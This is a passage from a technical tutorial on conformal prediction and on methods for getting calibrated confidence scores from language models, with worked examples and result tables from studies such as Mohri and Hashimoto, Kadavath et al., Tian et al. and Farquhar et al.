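Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the error rate is 10%. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, a label enters the set when its probability is at least 0.15. A new image with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of two labels. An image with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 gets one, while an image with 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 gets all four.

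A lower error rate makes the prediction sets larger. At 1%, k is 99, so the threshold is the highest calibration score. If that score is 0.99, the sets include every label with a probability of at least 0.01, and all three images get all four labels. The calibration set also has to be large enough. With eight calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so each prediction set has to include every label.

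The same steps work for numerical predictions. The score can be the prediction's absolute error, which makes the set an interval. If the 90th smallest absolute error among 99 patients is 5 mmHg, every new blood pressure prediction gets an interval of plus or minus 5 mmHg.

### Why the coverage guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. The training data can come from a different distribution, because only the calibration cases have to resemble the new ones (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*).

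The 99 calibration scores and the score of the new case's true label, which the analyst does not know yet, make 100 scores. If no two of them are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, because every ordering is equally likely. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it does not exceed the threshold, which is the 90th smallest calibration score, and the set includes the true label. If it is among the 10 largest, at least 90 calibration scores are below it, so it exceeds the threshold and the set misses the true label. The coverage is therefore exactly 90%.

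For other sample sizes and error rates, the same argument gives

P(true label is in the set) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1)

The coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Tied scores can only raise the coverage. The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new case. An analyst who instead took 90% of 99 and rounded down would use the 89th score and get 89% coverage.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the classifier or its probabilities. With two labels, temperature scaling does not change the sets, because it keeps the scores in the same order. A poor score leads to large sets, not low coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random noise, each set is a random selection of labels large enough to reach the target coverage. With 1,000 labels and an allowed error rate of 10%, each set would contain about 900 labels.

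Sets can be useless even for a classifier that is often right. Suppose the system from the first section, which was right 76% of the time and gave only scores of 0.9 and 0.6, has two labels, and its 1,000 outputs form the calibration set. At an allowed error rate of 20%, the threshold is 0.6, so outputs scored 0.9 get a set of one label and outputs scored 0.6 get both. At an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold rises to 0.9 and every set contains both labels, which gives 100% coverage but no information.

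### What the average conceals

The guarantee averages over calibration sets as well as new cases. An analyst has only one calibration set, and the coverage it produces may be above or below the target. If the scores have no ties, this coverage follows a beta distribution:

Coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋

With 99 calibration cases and a target error rate (α) of 10%, coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that many cases sufficient for most purposes. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how to allow for this variation. To be 95% sure that the true error rate is at most 10%, an analyst with 1,000 calibration cases can set α to about 8.5%.

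A more serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average over new cases. Suppose 80% of cases are easy, and the sets contain the true label in 97.5% of the easy cases but only 60% of the hard ones. The average is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But the 90% figure would badly mislead a user with a hard case, and more calibration data would not change this.

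Statisticians call the average over all cases marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is the stricter requirement that the sets reach the target for each possible input:

P(true label is in the set | input = x) ≥ 1 − α

Hullman and colleagues found that some applied papers describe conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty, as if the method provided conditional coverage. They compared this to a common misreading of 95% confidence intervals. A conformal set also does not indicate which of its members is most likely, so a user who sees only the set knows less about this than one who sees calibrated probabilities.

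### Why exact coverage for each case is out of reach

A method can trivially achieve 90% conditional coverage by ignoring the input and randomly outputting all labels 90% of the time and the empty set 10% of the time. Every case then has a 90% chance of coverage, but with 1,000 labels the average set contains 900 of them. Vovk proves that no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every possible distribution with smaller sets on average, unless the same inputs recur.

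The reason is that a finite dataset contains almost no information about any single point. Suppose a method leaves the label "fox" out of the set for a certain image more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that all images in a tiny region around this one showed foxes, while everything else stayed the same. If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost certainly contain no image from it. The method then receives the same data as before and still leaves out "fox" more than 10% of the time. Since "fox" is now the right answer, coverage for this image is below 90%. To guarantee 90% coverage in every such case, the method would have to include each label at least 90% of the time, for practically every image. For numerical predictions, the same argument leads to intervals of infinite expected length.

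A weaker requirement is to reach the target coverage only in groups above a certain size. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fall into one group that contains 10% of the people, its error rate is then at most 0.5% / 10% = 5%. But sets with 99.5% coverage can be too large to be useful, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the requirement applies to every conceivable group of that size.

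This result still allows guarantees for a restricted collection of groups. A patient mainly wants accurate predictions for similar patients, and Barber and colleagues construct a method that guarantees coverage for such groups. The richer the collection of groups, the wider the intervals have to be. Another option is to make assumptions about the data. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites a method that achieves approximate conditional coverage if the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

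### Separate thresholds and adaptive sets

An analyst who knows the important groups in advance can fix this by running the algorithm separately in each. In the example with easy and hard cases, the threshold for hard cases rises until their coverage reaches 90%, while the threshold for easy cases can fall. However, each threshold is then based on less data. If 20 of the 99 calibration cases are hard, the threshold for hard cases is the 19th smallest of 20 scores, and its coverage has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, compared with three when all 99 cases share one threshold.

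The groups can also be defined by the true label. A hospital may want 95% coverage both among patients who have cancer and among those who do not, since average coverage could be high even if many cancers were missed. The analyst computes one threshold from the calibration cases with cancer and another from those without. A new patient's true label is unknown, so the method compares the score for "cancer" with the first threshold and the score for "no cancer" with the second. Vovk gives spam detection as an example where the two error rates should differ, because losing a genuine email does more harm than letting spam through.

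If there are no obvious groups, a different nonconformity score can spread the errors more evenly. Angelopoulos and Bates note that using 1 minus the probability as the score gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. For example, if an image has seven possible labels, one with a probability of 0.40 and six with 0.10 each, the earlier cutoff of 0.15 leaves only the first label in the set, even though the classifier gives it only a 40% chance of being correct.

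Adaptive prediction sets avoid this. Their score for a label is the sum of its probability and the probabilities of all more likely labels. The method adds labels from most to least likely until their total probability reaches the threshold, which again comes from the calibration set. The table compares the two scores, assuming an adaptive threshold of 0.88.

| Probabilities | Labels with probability of at least 0.15 | Labels in the adaptive set |
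|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.40, then six labels at 0.10 | 1 | 6 |

The adaptive score still guarantees only marginal coverage. How well it adapts to hard cases depends on whether the classifier's probabilities reflect their difficulty. An analyst can check how well it adapts by computing coverage on test data separately for small and large prediction sets, or for different groups of inputs.

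Adaptive sets can become very large when a classifier spreads small probabilities over many labels. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking. In tests with nine ImageNet classifiers, both the plain and the penalized versions had almost exactly the intended coverage. The penalized sets were much smaller on average, and they were smaller for easy images than for difficult ones. Adding labels until their probabilities summed to the target, without a conformal threshold, gave slightly too little coverage, even after the temperature correction.

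Numerical predictions need a similar adjustment, because the absolute error gives every case an interval of the same width. Dividing the error by an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty gives less certain predictions wider intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer to train a model that predicts a lower and an upper limit directly. The calibration set then determines how far to move both limits outwards or inwards.

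### Errors other than a missing label

A set either contains the true label or misses it, but many tasks have partial errors. A program that outlines tumours on a scan may miss 5% of a tumour's pixels or all of them. Conformal risk control extends the method to any bounded loss that can only shrink as the output grows. Here the loss is the share of tumour pixels that the outline misses. The analyst lowers the probability at which a pixel counts as tumour until the average loss on the calibration set is at most

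α − (B − α)/n

where B is the largest possible loss. With α = 0.1, B = 1 and 1,000 calibration scans, the limit is 0.0991. The expected loss on a new scan is then at most 0.1. The average again conceals differences between cases. A program that finds nine tumours completely and misses the tenth altogether also has an average loss of 0.1.

The share of false alarms among the marked pixels does not always shrink as the outline grows, so this method cannot control it. A related procedure, Learn then Test, runs a statistical test on each possible threshold and keeps only those for which the calibration data give strong evidence that the error rate is acceptable. It can, for example, keep the share of false alarms at or below 10% for at least nine in ten calibration sets.

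### When new cases differ from the calibration set

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer applies. Suppose coverage is 97.5% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones. If those rates stay the same but the share of hard cases rises from 20% to 50%, average coverage falls from 90% to about 79%.

Weighted conformal prediction can correct this kind of shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the share of such inputs now divided by their share before. In the example, hard cases get a weight of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 and easy ones 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, with a small allowance for the new case. Hard cases tend to have higher scores, so the threshold rises and the average coverage returns to 90%.

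The method requires the analyst to know or estimate how the mix has changed. It also makes the threshold less precise, because a few heavily weighted cases strongly influence it. With 79 easy and 20 hard calibration cases, the weighted data give about the same precision as 63 unweighted cases.

When the data change gradually and in unknown ways, the analyst can give recent cases more weight, for instance by reducing the weight by 1% with each step into the past. Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower limit for the resulting coverage:

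Coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · Σᵢ wᵢ εᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of the total weight that calibration case i receives, and εᵢ measures how far its distribution is from that of the new case, on a scale from 0 to 1. If every distance is 0.05 and the target is 90%, the coverage is at least about 80%. In practice nobody knows the distances exactly, so the formula justifies using recent data but rarely gives a reliable figure.

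Online methods, which Hullman and colleagues mention as a separate line of research, adjust the threshold after each outcome. A simple version does this by changing the error rate used to compute the next set. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, it lowers that rate by 0.009 after a miss, which makes the next set larger, and raises it by 0.001 after a hit. These changes cancel out at nine hits per miss, so the share of misses approaches 10% in the long run, whatever the data. The method needs the true answer soon after each prediction, which is realistic for weather forecasts but often not for diagnoses. It also guarantees only an average over time, so a run of misses after a sudden change can be offset later by sets that are larger than necessary.

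Coverage sometimes stays close to its target under a shift even without such adjustments. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (Badkul and Xie, 2025) tests predictions of how strongly drug-like molecules bind to proteins, using molecules with unfamiliar core structures and a coverage target of 90%. It compares standard split conformal prediction with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. The paper's own method, TESSERA, combines several expert networks and sets the width of each conformal interval by either the disagreement between the experts or the variance they predict. The ranking error in the last column measures how poorly the uncertainty estimates sort predictions by their actual error.

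| Method | Coverage | Mean interval width | Ranking error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 16% | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Standard split conformal | 91% | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| TESSERA, expert disagreement | 91% | 4.03 | 0.64 |
| TESSERA, predicted variance | 91% | 4.76 | 0.58 |

The 91% coverage was measured on this dataset. No theorem guarantees it for unfamiliar molecules, and Badkul and Xie acknowledge that coverage can fall under other shifts. The table also shows that a method's coverage is separate from how well it ranks its errors. Monte Carlo dropout had by far the worst coverage but ranked its errors almost as well as the best method. Standard conformal prediction reached the target coverage, but its intervals were nearly constant in width, so they give little indication of which predictions are poor.

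### Sets of answers from a language model

For a multiple-choice question, a language model can assign a probability to each option, so the standard algorithm applies. Open-ended questions are harder because nobody can list and score every possible answer. One could form a set of possible next words at each step, but coverage for single words does not guarantee that the whole answer is correct.

Another approach is to draw several answers from the model and collect them in a set, using calibration questions to decide when to stop and which answers to keep. The aim is for the set to contain at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate. Draws from the same model often repeat the same mistake, so four draws that each have a 50% chance of being right would then contain a right answer less often than the 94% expected if they were independent. If the model cannot produce an acceptable answer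 to 15% of the questions within the permitted number of draws, no stopping rule can reach 90% coverage. The user also has to choose among the answers in the set, which may contradict each other.

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return a single text instead of a set of answers, and make it less specific until it is likely enough to be right. A vaguer statement allows a larger set of possibilities. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" would be true of any birthplace in the state, while a statement that names the farm would be true of only one. A statement is correct if its set of possibilities contains the truth, so a guarantee of how often the set contains the truth is also a guarantee of how often the statement is correct.

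### Removing claims until the error rate is acceptable

In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, GPT-4 answered a question and then split its answer into separate claims. To score each claim, the researchers generated five more answers to the same question and had GPT-4 count how many contained the claim. They deleted the claims that scored below a threshold, and GPT-4 merged the rest into a new text.

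The threshold comes from calibration answers in which people have marked each claim as true or false. Each answer has a lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. If an answer has claims with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the claim with a score of 3 is false, the threshold has to be 4, which also removes the claim with a score of 1, even if it is true. With 99 calibration answers and an error rate of 20%, the final threshold is the 80th smallest of these values. The earlier proof still applies, with whole answers in place of labels, so at least 80% of new answers will contain no false claim after filtering if the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions.

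This is a strict standard, because a single false claim makes the whole text count as wrong. If a text contains ten independent claims, each needs about a 98% chance of being true for the text to have an 80% chance of being entirely correct. The guarantee also does not ensure that the text is useful, since an empty text contains no false claims and so counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 inputs from each of three datasets:

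| Task | Texts without a false claim, before filtering | After filtering | Share of claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies (FActScore) | about 25% | about 80% | about half |
| Search-engine questions (Natural Questions) | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | about 75% | about 15 points higher | about a tenth |

The share of claims removed therefore depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. These figures come from GPT-4, and a more accurate model with equally good scores would lose fewer claims at the same target. Most biographies lost around half of their claims, so the method did not reach its target simply by returning nothing for the difficult cases. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations,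 but kept his profession, his newspaper and his books.

The share of claims removed can understate how much less useful an answer becomes. One mathematics problem asked for the sum of i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the second term wrong, so its sum was 3i instead of i. The filter kept the correct steps for the other two terms but removed the false ones, including the final result, which left the question unanswered.

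Mohri and Hashimoto also tried a weaker guarantee, requiring only a certain share of the remaining claims to be true, but found that it kept few additional claims. Across repeated random splits of the data into 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of correct texts matched the target on average but had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of that variation comes from the small test sets, but a threshold based on 25 answers is also imprecise. The guarantee still holds only on average across questions, so biographies of obscure people may be correct much less often than those of famous ones.

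## Obtaining a confidence score from a language model

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so its highest probability can serve as a confidence score. A language model that answers in free text has no such list. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it can express the same answer in many ways. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50, "It's Paris" 0.30, "The capital is Paris" 0.15 and "Lyon" 0.05. It will name Paris 95% of the time, although no single wording has a probability above 0.50. The probability of the exact wording therefore doesn't measure how likely the answer is to be right.

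The problem disappears if the model picks from lettered options, because each answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on many kinds of multiple-choice question in this format. Calibration became much worse when they replaced one option with "none of the above", which the model chose too rarely. But most questions don't come with options, so analysts need other ways to get a score.

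### Probabilities of tokens and sequences

The cheapest score uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the question and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer | question) = Πᵢ P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Because each factor is at most 1, longer answers tend to get lower probabilities. A single token with a probability of 0.95 scores 0.95, while twenty such tokens score 0.36. Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the logarithms of the N token probabilities instead of adding them up:

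Normalised score = exp[(1/N) · Σᵢ ln P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)]

After length normalisation, both answers score 0.95. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that this method has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification. It can also hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. In a 20-token sentence about the opening of a bridge, the year may be the only uncertain part. If the year has a probability of 0.3 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the product is 0.25, but the normalised score is 0.93.

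Neither number is a calibrated probability of being right. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) rescales the logarithm of the sequence probability so that the most probable answer in a test set gets 1 and the least probable 2% get 0. The resulting score depends on the other answers in the set, so the least probable ones would score 0 even if every answer were right. A correction fitted to labelled examples, such as Platt scaling, avoids this.

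Sequence probability fails when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. This can become more common after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which many developers use to train models to produce answers that people prefer. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's multiple-choice probabilities were very poorly calibrated after RLHF, but that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests.

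### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also used a lettered choice to assess free-text answers. The model first answers the question. A second prompt repeats the question, shows the "proposed answer" and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to option A. The wording of the original answer no longer affects the score directly, because the model only chooses between two letters.

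Computing P(True) takes one additional short call to the model. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. With 20 examples with known verdicts in the prompt, calibration was good, but the examples did less to help the score rank right answers above wrong ones. The method therefore works best if the analyst already has some labelled questions of the same kind.

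A model has difficulty judging its own answers because it generated them based on the high probability it assigned them. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the judging model's size. Kadavath and colleagues got better results by first showing the model five of its own sampled answers. For a question about the third president of the United States, they listed James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, then asked whether Monroe was correct. The list helped considerably with short answers, but less with computer programs and written-out solutions to mathematics problems. The method also requires the model to answer the question five times.

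### Verbalised confidence

An even simpler method is to ask the model for both an answer and the probability that it is correct, and to use the stated probability as the score. This uses a few extra tokens and requires no access to the model's internal probabilities. However, the model generates the stated number as text, and nothing in the method makes it match those internal probabilities.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared several prompts that ask a model for its confidence, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2, all trained with RLHF. Some prompts asked for the answer and the confidence together, while others asked for the confidence in a second turn. Some asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the most probable guess. Others asked for a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely" instead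 of a number. The researchers converted these phrases to numbers using either a survey of 123 people or histogram binning with phrases as bins, which gave each phrase the share of its answers that were correct on a separate set of questions.

The table gives the ECE of some of these methods for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school science questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

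| Source of the score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated number, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated number, asked for in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Stated numbers, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrases, converted using separate questions | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that a model's stated confidence is often better calibrated than its own probabilities. Most of the models' providers did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by drawing ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. For those models, they were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. Better calibration did not always come with better discrimination. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had an expected calibration error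 of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for sample agreement. But the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, for which higher is better, was 0.937 for stated confidence and 0.950 for sample agreement. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence did better on both measures.

Asking for several guesses usually improved calibration, much as considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. Asking the model to reason step by step did not usually help. Small changes in the prompt can affect calibration a lot, as the rows for one and two turns show. The tests covered only short factual answers from models that are now several generations old.

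Language models often give a high confidence score for almost every answer. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on school mathematics problems. Its average stated confidence was 98.8%, but it answered 65% of the problems correctly. If the scores hardly vary, recalibration can correct their average but cannot identify which answers are wrong. Training can change the scores a model gives.

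### Agreement among repeated samples

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of samples that match an answer as that answer's confidence score. The samples have to involve some randomness, which the sampling temperature controls by dividing the logits of the next token. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so its answers would agree nearly perfectly whether they were right or wrong. The score therefore depends on the temperature, which is unrelated to the question.

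The analyst also has to decide when two answers match. Comparing the exact words would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. One alternative is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how similar the embeddings are. This can miss small but important differences. Farquhar and colleagues mention a question about the cancer drug sotorasib, to which a model sometimes gave the correct target, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Another alternative is to use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another. Hobelsberger and colleagues used both kinds of comparison and averaged over all pairs of answers to get the score.

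Measuring agreement among ten samples takes about ten times as much computation as generating one answer, plus the comparisons. The score is also imprecise. If a model gives a certain answer 70% of the time, the share of ten samples with that answer will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. More samples reduce this error. The main problem is that a model may repeat the same wrong answer, which more samples cannot fix. If it has learned a popular misconception and states it every time, the misconception gets the highest possible score.

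### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy uses the same samples but measures how much their meanings vary. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten answers and group two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" go in the same group, although "Paris" would not imply the full sentence without the question. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to compare answers and, to save computation, compared each new answer only with the first member of each existing group.

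If the model's token probabilities are available, the method adds up the sequence probabilities in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. Otherwise it uses each group's share of the samples, which worked about as well. With p_c for the probability of group c, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose ten answers to the question about the bridge fall into three groups. Seven give 1932 in various wordings, two give 1930 and one gives 1924. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is

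SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if they all had different meanings. An entropy computed from exact wording would also be 2.30 if all ten answers were worded differently, even though seven of them agree on the year.

The table compares semantic entropy with two forms of agreement. In the column for pairs, each pair of answers scores 1 if both are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

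| Sizes of the groups | Share of the largest group | Share of pairs that agree | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The share of the largest group is the same in the first three rows, but the entropy rises as the other answers become more scattered. The two measures can also rank questions differently. The most common answer has a larger share in the 7, 2, 1 case than in the 6, 4 case, which suggests less uncertainty, but the entropy is also higher, which suggests more. Testing is needed to find out which ranking predicts errors better. Answers split between two dates may reflect some information about the subject, while answers that give a new date every few attempts may be guesses.

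Agreement is calculated separately for each answer, while a question has only one entropy score. If the user receives 1930, simple agreement gives that answer 0.2. The entropy is 0.80 whichever answer the user receives, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Entropy is also not a probability, so an analyst who wants one has to fit a correction on a calibration set.

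Grouping the answers can also introduce errors. In one case, Farquhar and colleagues' method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, and so treated the model as uncertain about when a television service had started. If two of the seven answers for 1932 gave a full date and formed their own group, the four groups would contain 5, 2, 2 and 1 answers. The entropy would rise from 0.80 to 1.22, and the agreement on the main answer would fall from 0.7 to 0.5.

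Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. They state that the method does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as those learned from false statements in its training data.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

While a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A small classifier can learn to predict from them whether an answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to produce such a score from the question alone, before it writes any answer, and called the score P(IK), for "I know". The model answered each training question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "knows" and 10 times with "does not know". The researchers added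 an output to the network that read the activations at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that takes less computation, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a logistic regression to its final activations.

Once trained, the classifier adds almost no computation per answer, but it requires access to the model's activations and a large set of questions with known answers. It also learns patterns specific to those questions. Kadavath and colleagues' classifier, trained only on trivia, had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but 0.61 on a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage. Its Brier score on that test was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would achieve, because it gave low scores to nearly everything. Training on four kinds of task, including the missing-word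 task, raised the AUROC to 0.85 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108. Farquhar and colleagues' simpler classifier also did worse on types of question it had not seen in training.

A score for the question can also reflect how hard the question is for any model, rather than what this model has learned. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different training data. Each model's classifier predicted that model's successes somewhat better than it predicted the other model's. The score also rose when the prompt contained a source that answered the question, although the classifier was trained only on questions by themselves.

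### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Many methods first have a language model split an answer into separate claims, to score each one. A biography, for example, may contain 25 claims, some true and some false, and a single score for the whole text would not show which ones to check. Sampling several biographies and comparing them as wholes would not help much, because one may begin with the person's family and another with their career.

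In the simplest method, the model generates m further answers to the original prompt, and an NLI model estimates whether each of them implies the claim:

Score of the claim = (1/m) · Σⱼ P(answer j implies the claim)

A claim in a language model's answer can be scored by generating other answers to the same prompt and measuring the share that clearly imply the claim. If six of ten other biographies clearly imply that a person was born in Leeds, the claim scores 0.6. Mohri and Hashimoto scored claims with a version of this method. A true but minor detail can get a low score because most of the other answers leave it out. Counting the answers that don't contradict the claim avoids this problem, but it gives a high score to a false detail that no other answer mentions.

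Farquhar and colleagues used a different method to score 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The claim's uncertainty score was the average entropy across its questions.

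This method depends on finding a suitable question. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and writer, so different answers do not indicate an error. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" already contains the claim. A full sentence listing all her professions would be easier to turn into a question, but a sentence can combine true and false claims, which makes a single score harder to interpret.

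Checking 25 claims against ten other answers takes 250 comparisons. If those answers are also split into about 25 claims each, comparing every original claim with every new one takes about 6,250. Bouchard and colleagues left this variant out of their study because it requires so many comparisons.

Some applications also need a score for the whole answer. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, nine scored 0.95 and one scored 0.2, and the scores are calibrated. Their average, 0.88, is the expected share of true claims. If the claims are independent, the probability that all ten are true is the product of the scores, 0.13. The average may be adequate for judging a text's overall reliability, but for a drug prescription the doubtful claim matters most.

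### When the provider returns only text

Many people use language models through an application programming interface (API), and the provider decides what the API returns. Bouchard and colleagues could not compute sequence probabilities for Llama 4 because the API they used did not provide them, even though anyone can download and run the model. The table shows what each method requires.

| Method | Possible with text alone? | Extra cost per answer |
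|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | No, needs token probabilities | Almost none |
| P(True) | Yes, by repeating the true-or-false question | One short call with token probabilities, about ten without |
| Verbalised confidence | Yes | A few tokens |
| Sample agreement | Yes | About ten more answers, plus comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, using the size of each group | About ten more answers, plus comparisons |
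| Activation-based classifier | No, needs activations | Almost none after training |

Claim-level scoring also works with text alone if it relies on samples. A user who can see only text therefore has to choose between a number that the model states and scores based on repeated answers, which take more computation. If the model runs on the user's own hardware, all six methods are available.

### What changes with reasoning models

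Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their final answer, which makes the probability of that answer harder to interpret. Once the reasoning has reached "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, even if it made a mistake ten steps earlier. Resampling only the final line would therefore give the same answer nearly every time. Measuring the uncertainty of the result requires sampling the whole chain several times, and each sample can take thousands of tokens.

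The meaning of a stated confidence now also depends on whether the model states it before or after reasoning, a distinction that *CALIBER* (2026) makes. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate whether it will solve the question, much like P(IK). Afterwards, it can estimate whether its particular answer is correct. A model that solves a kind of problem 60% of the time should state about 0.6 before reasoning. Its stated confidence afterwards should be higher if its solution checks out and lower if it ran into a contradiction.

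Some evidence suggests that reasoning improves the confidence estimate a model gives afterward. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) attributes the improvement to "slow thinking", in which reasoning models often write phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" that other models rarely use. Tian and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not improve stated confidence, but they tested models that were not trained to reason this way, so their finding may not apply to newer ones.

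The length of the chain also gives some indication of whether an answer is correct. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains generally went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence on difficult science and general-knowledge questions. In small models, ECE rose modestly once chains exceeded 10,000 tokens, so the models' confidence did not fall as much as their accuracy. In DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, confidence dropped more sharply and ECE stayed lower. Hard questions probably produce both long chains and errors, so these results do not show that longer reasoning causes mistakes.

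The weakness of length normalisation is worse over a chain of thousands of tokens, because a single bad step barely changes the average token probability. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) cites work on reasoning chains that instead uses local signals, such as the confidence of the least certain step.

### Agents that search, run code and take many steps

An agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and can use tools such as a search engine. The tools' results affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after additional training in using it. For factual questions the tool was web search, and for mathematics it was a program that runs code. The table gives the average stated confidence on questions that the model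 got wrong in all three settings.

| Questions | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, additional training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (Natural Questions) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Factual, several steps (HotpotQA) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

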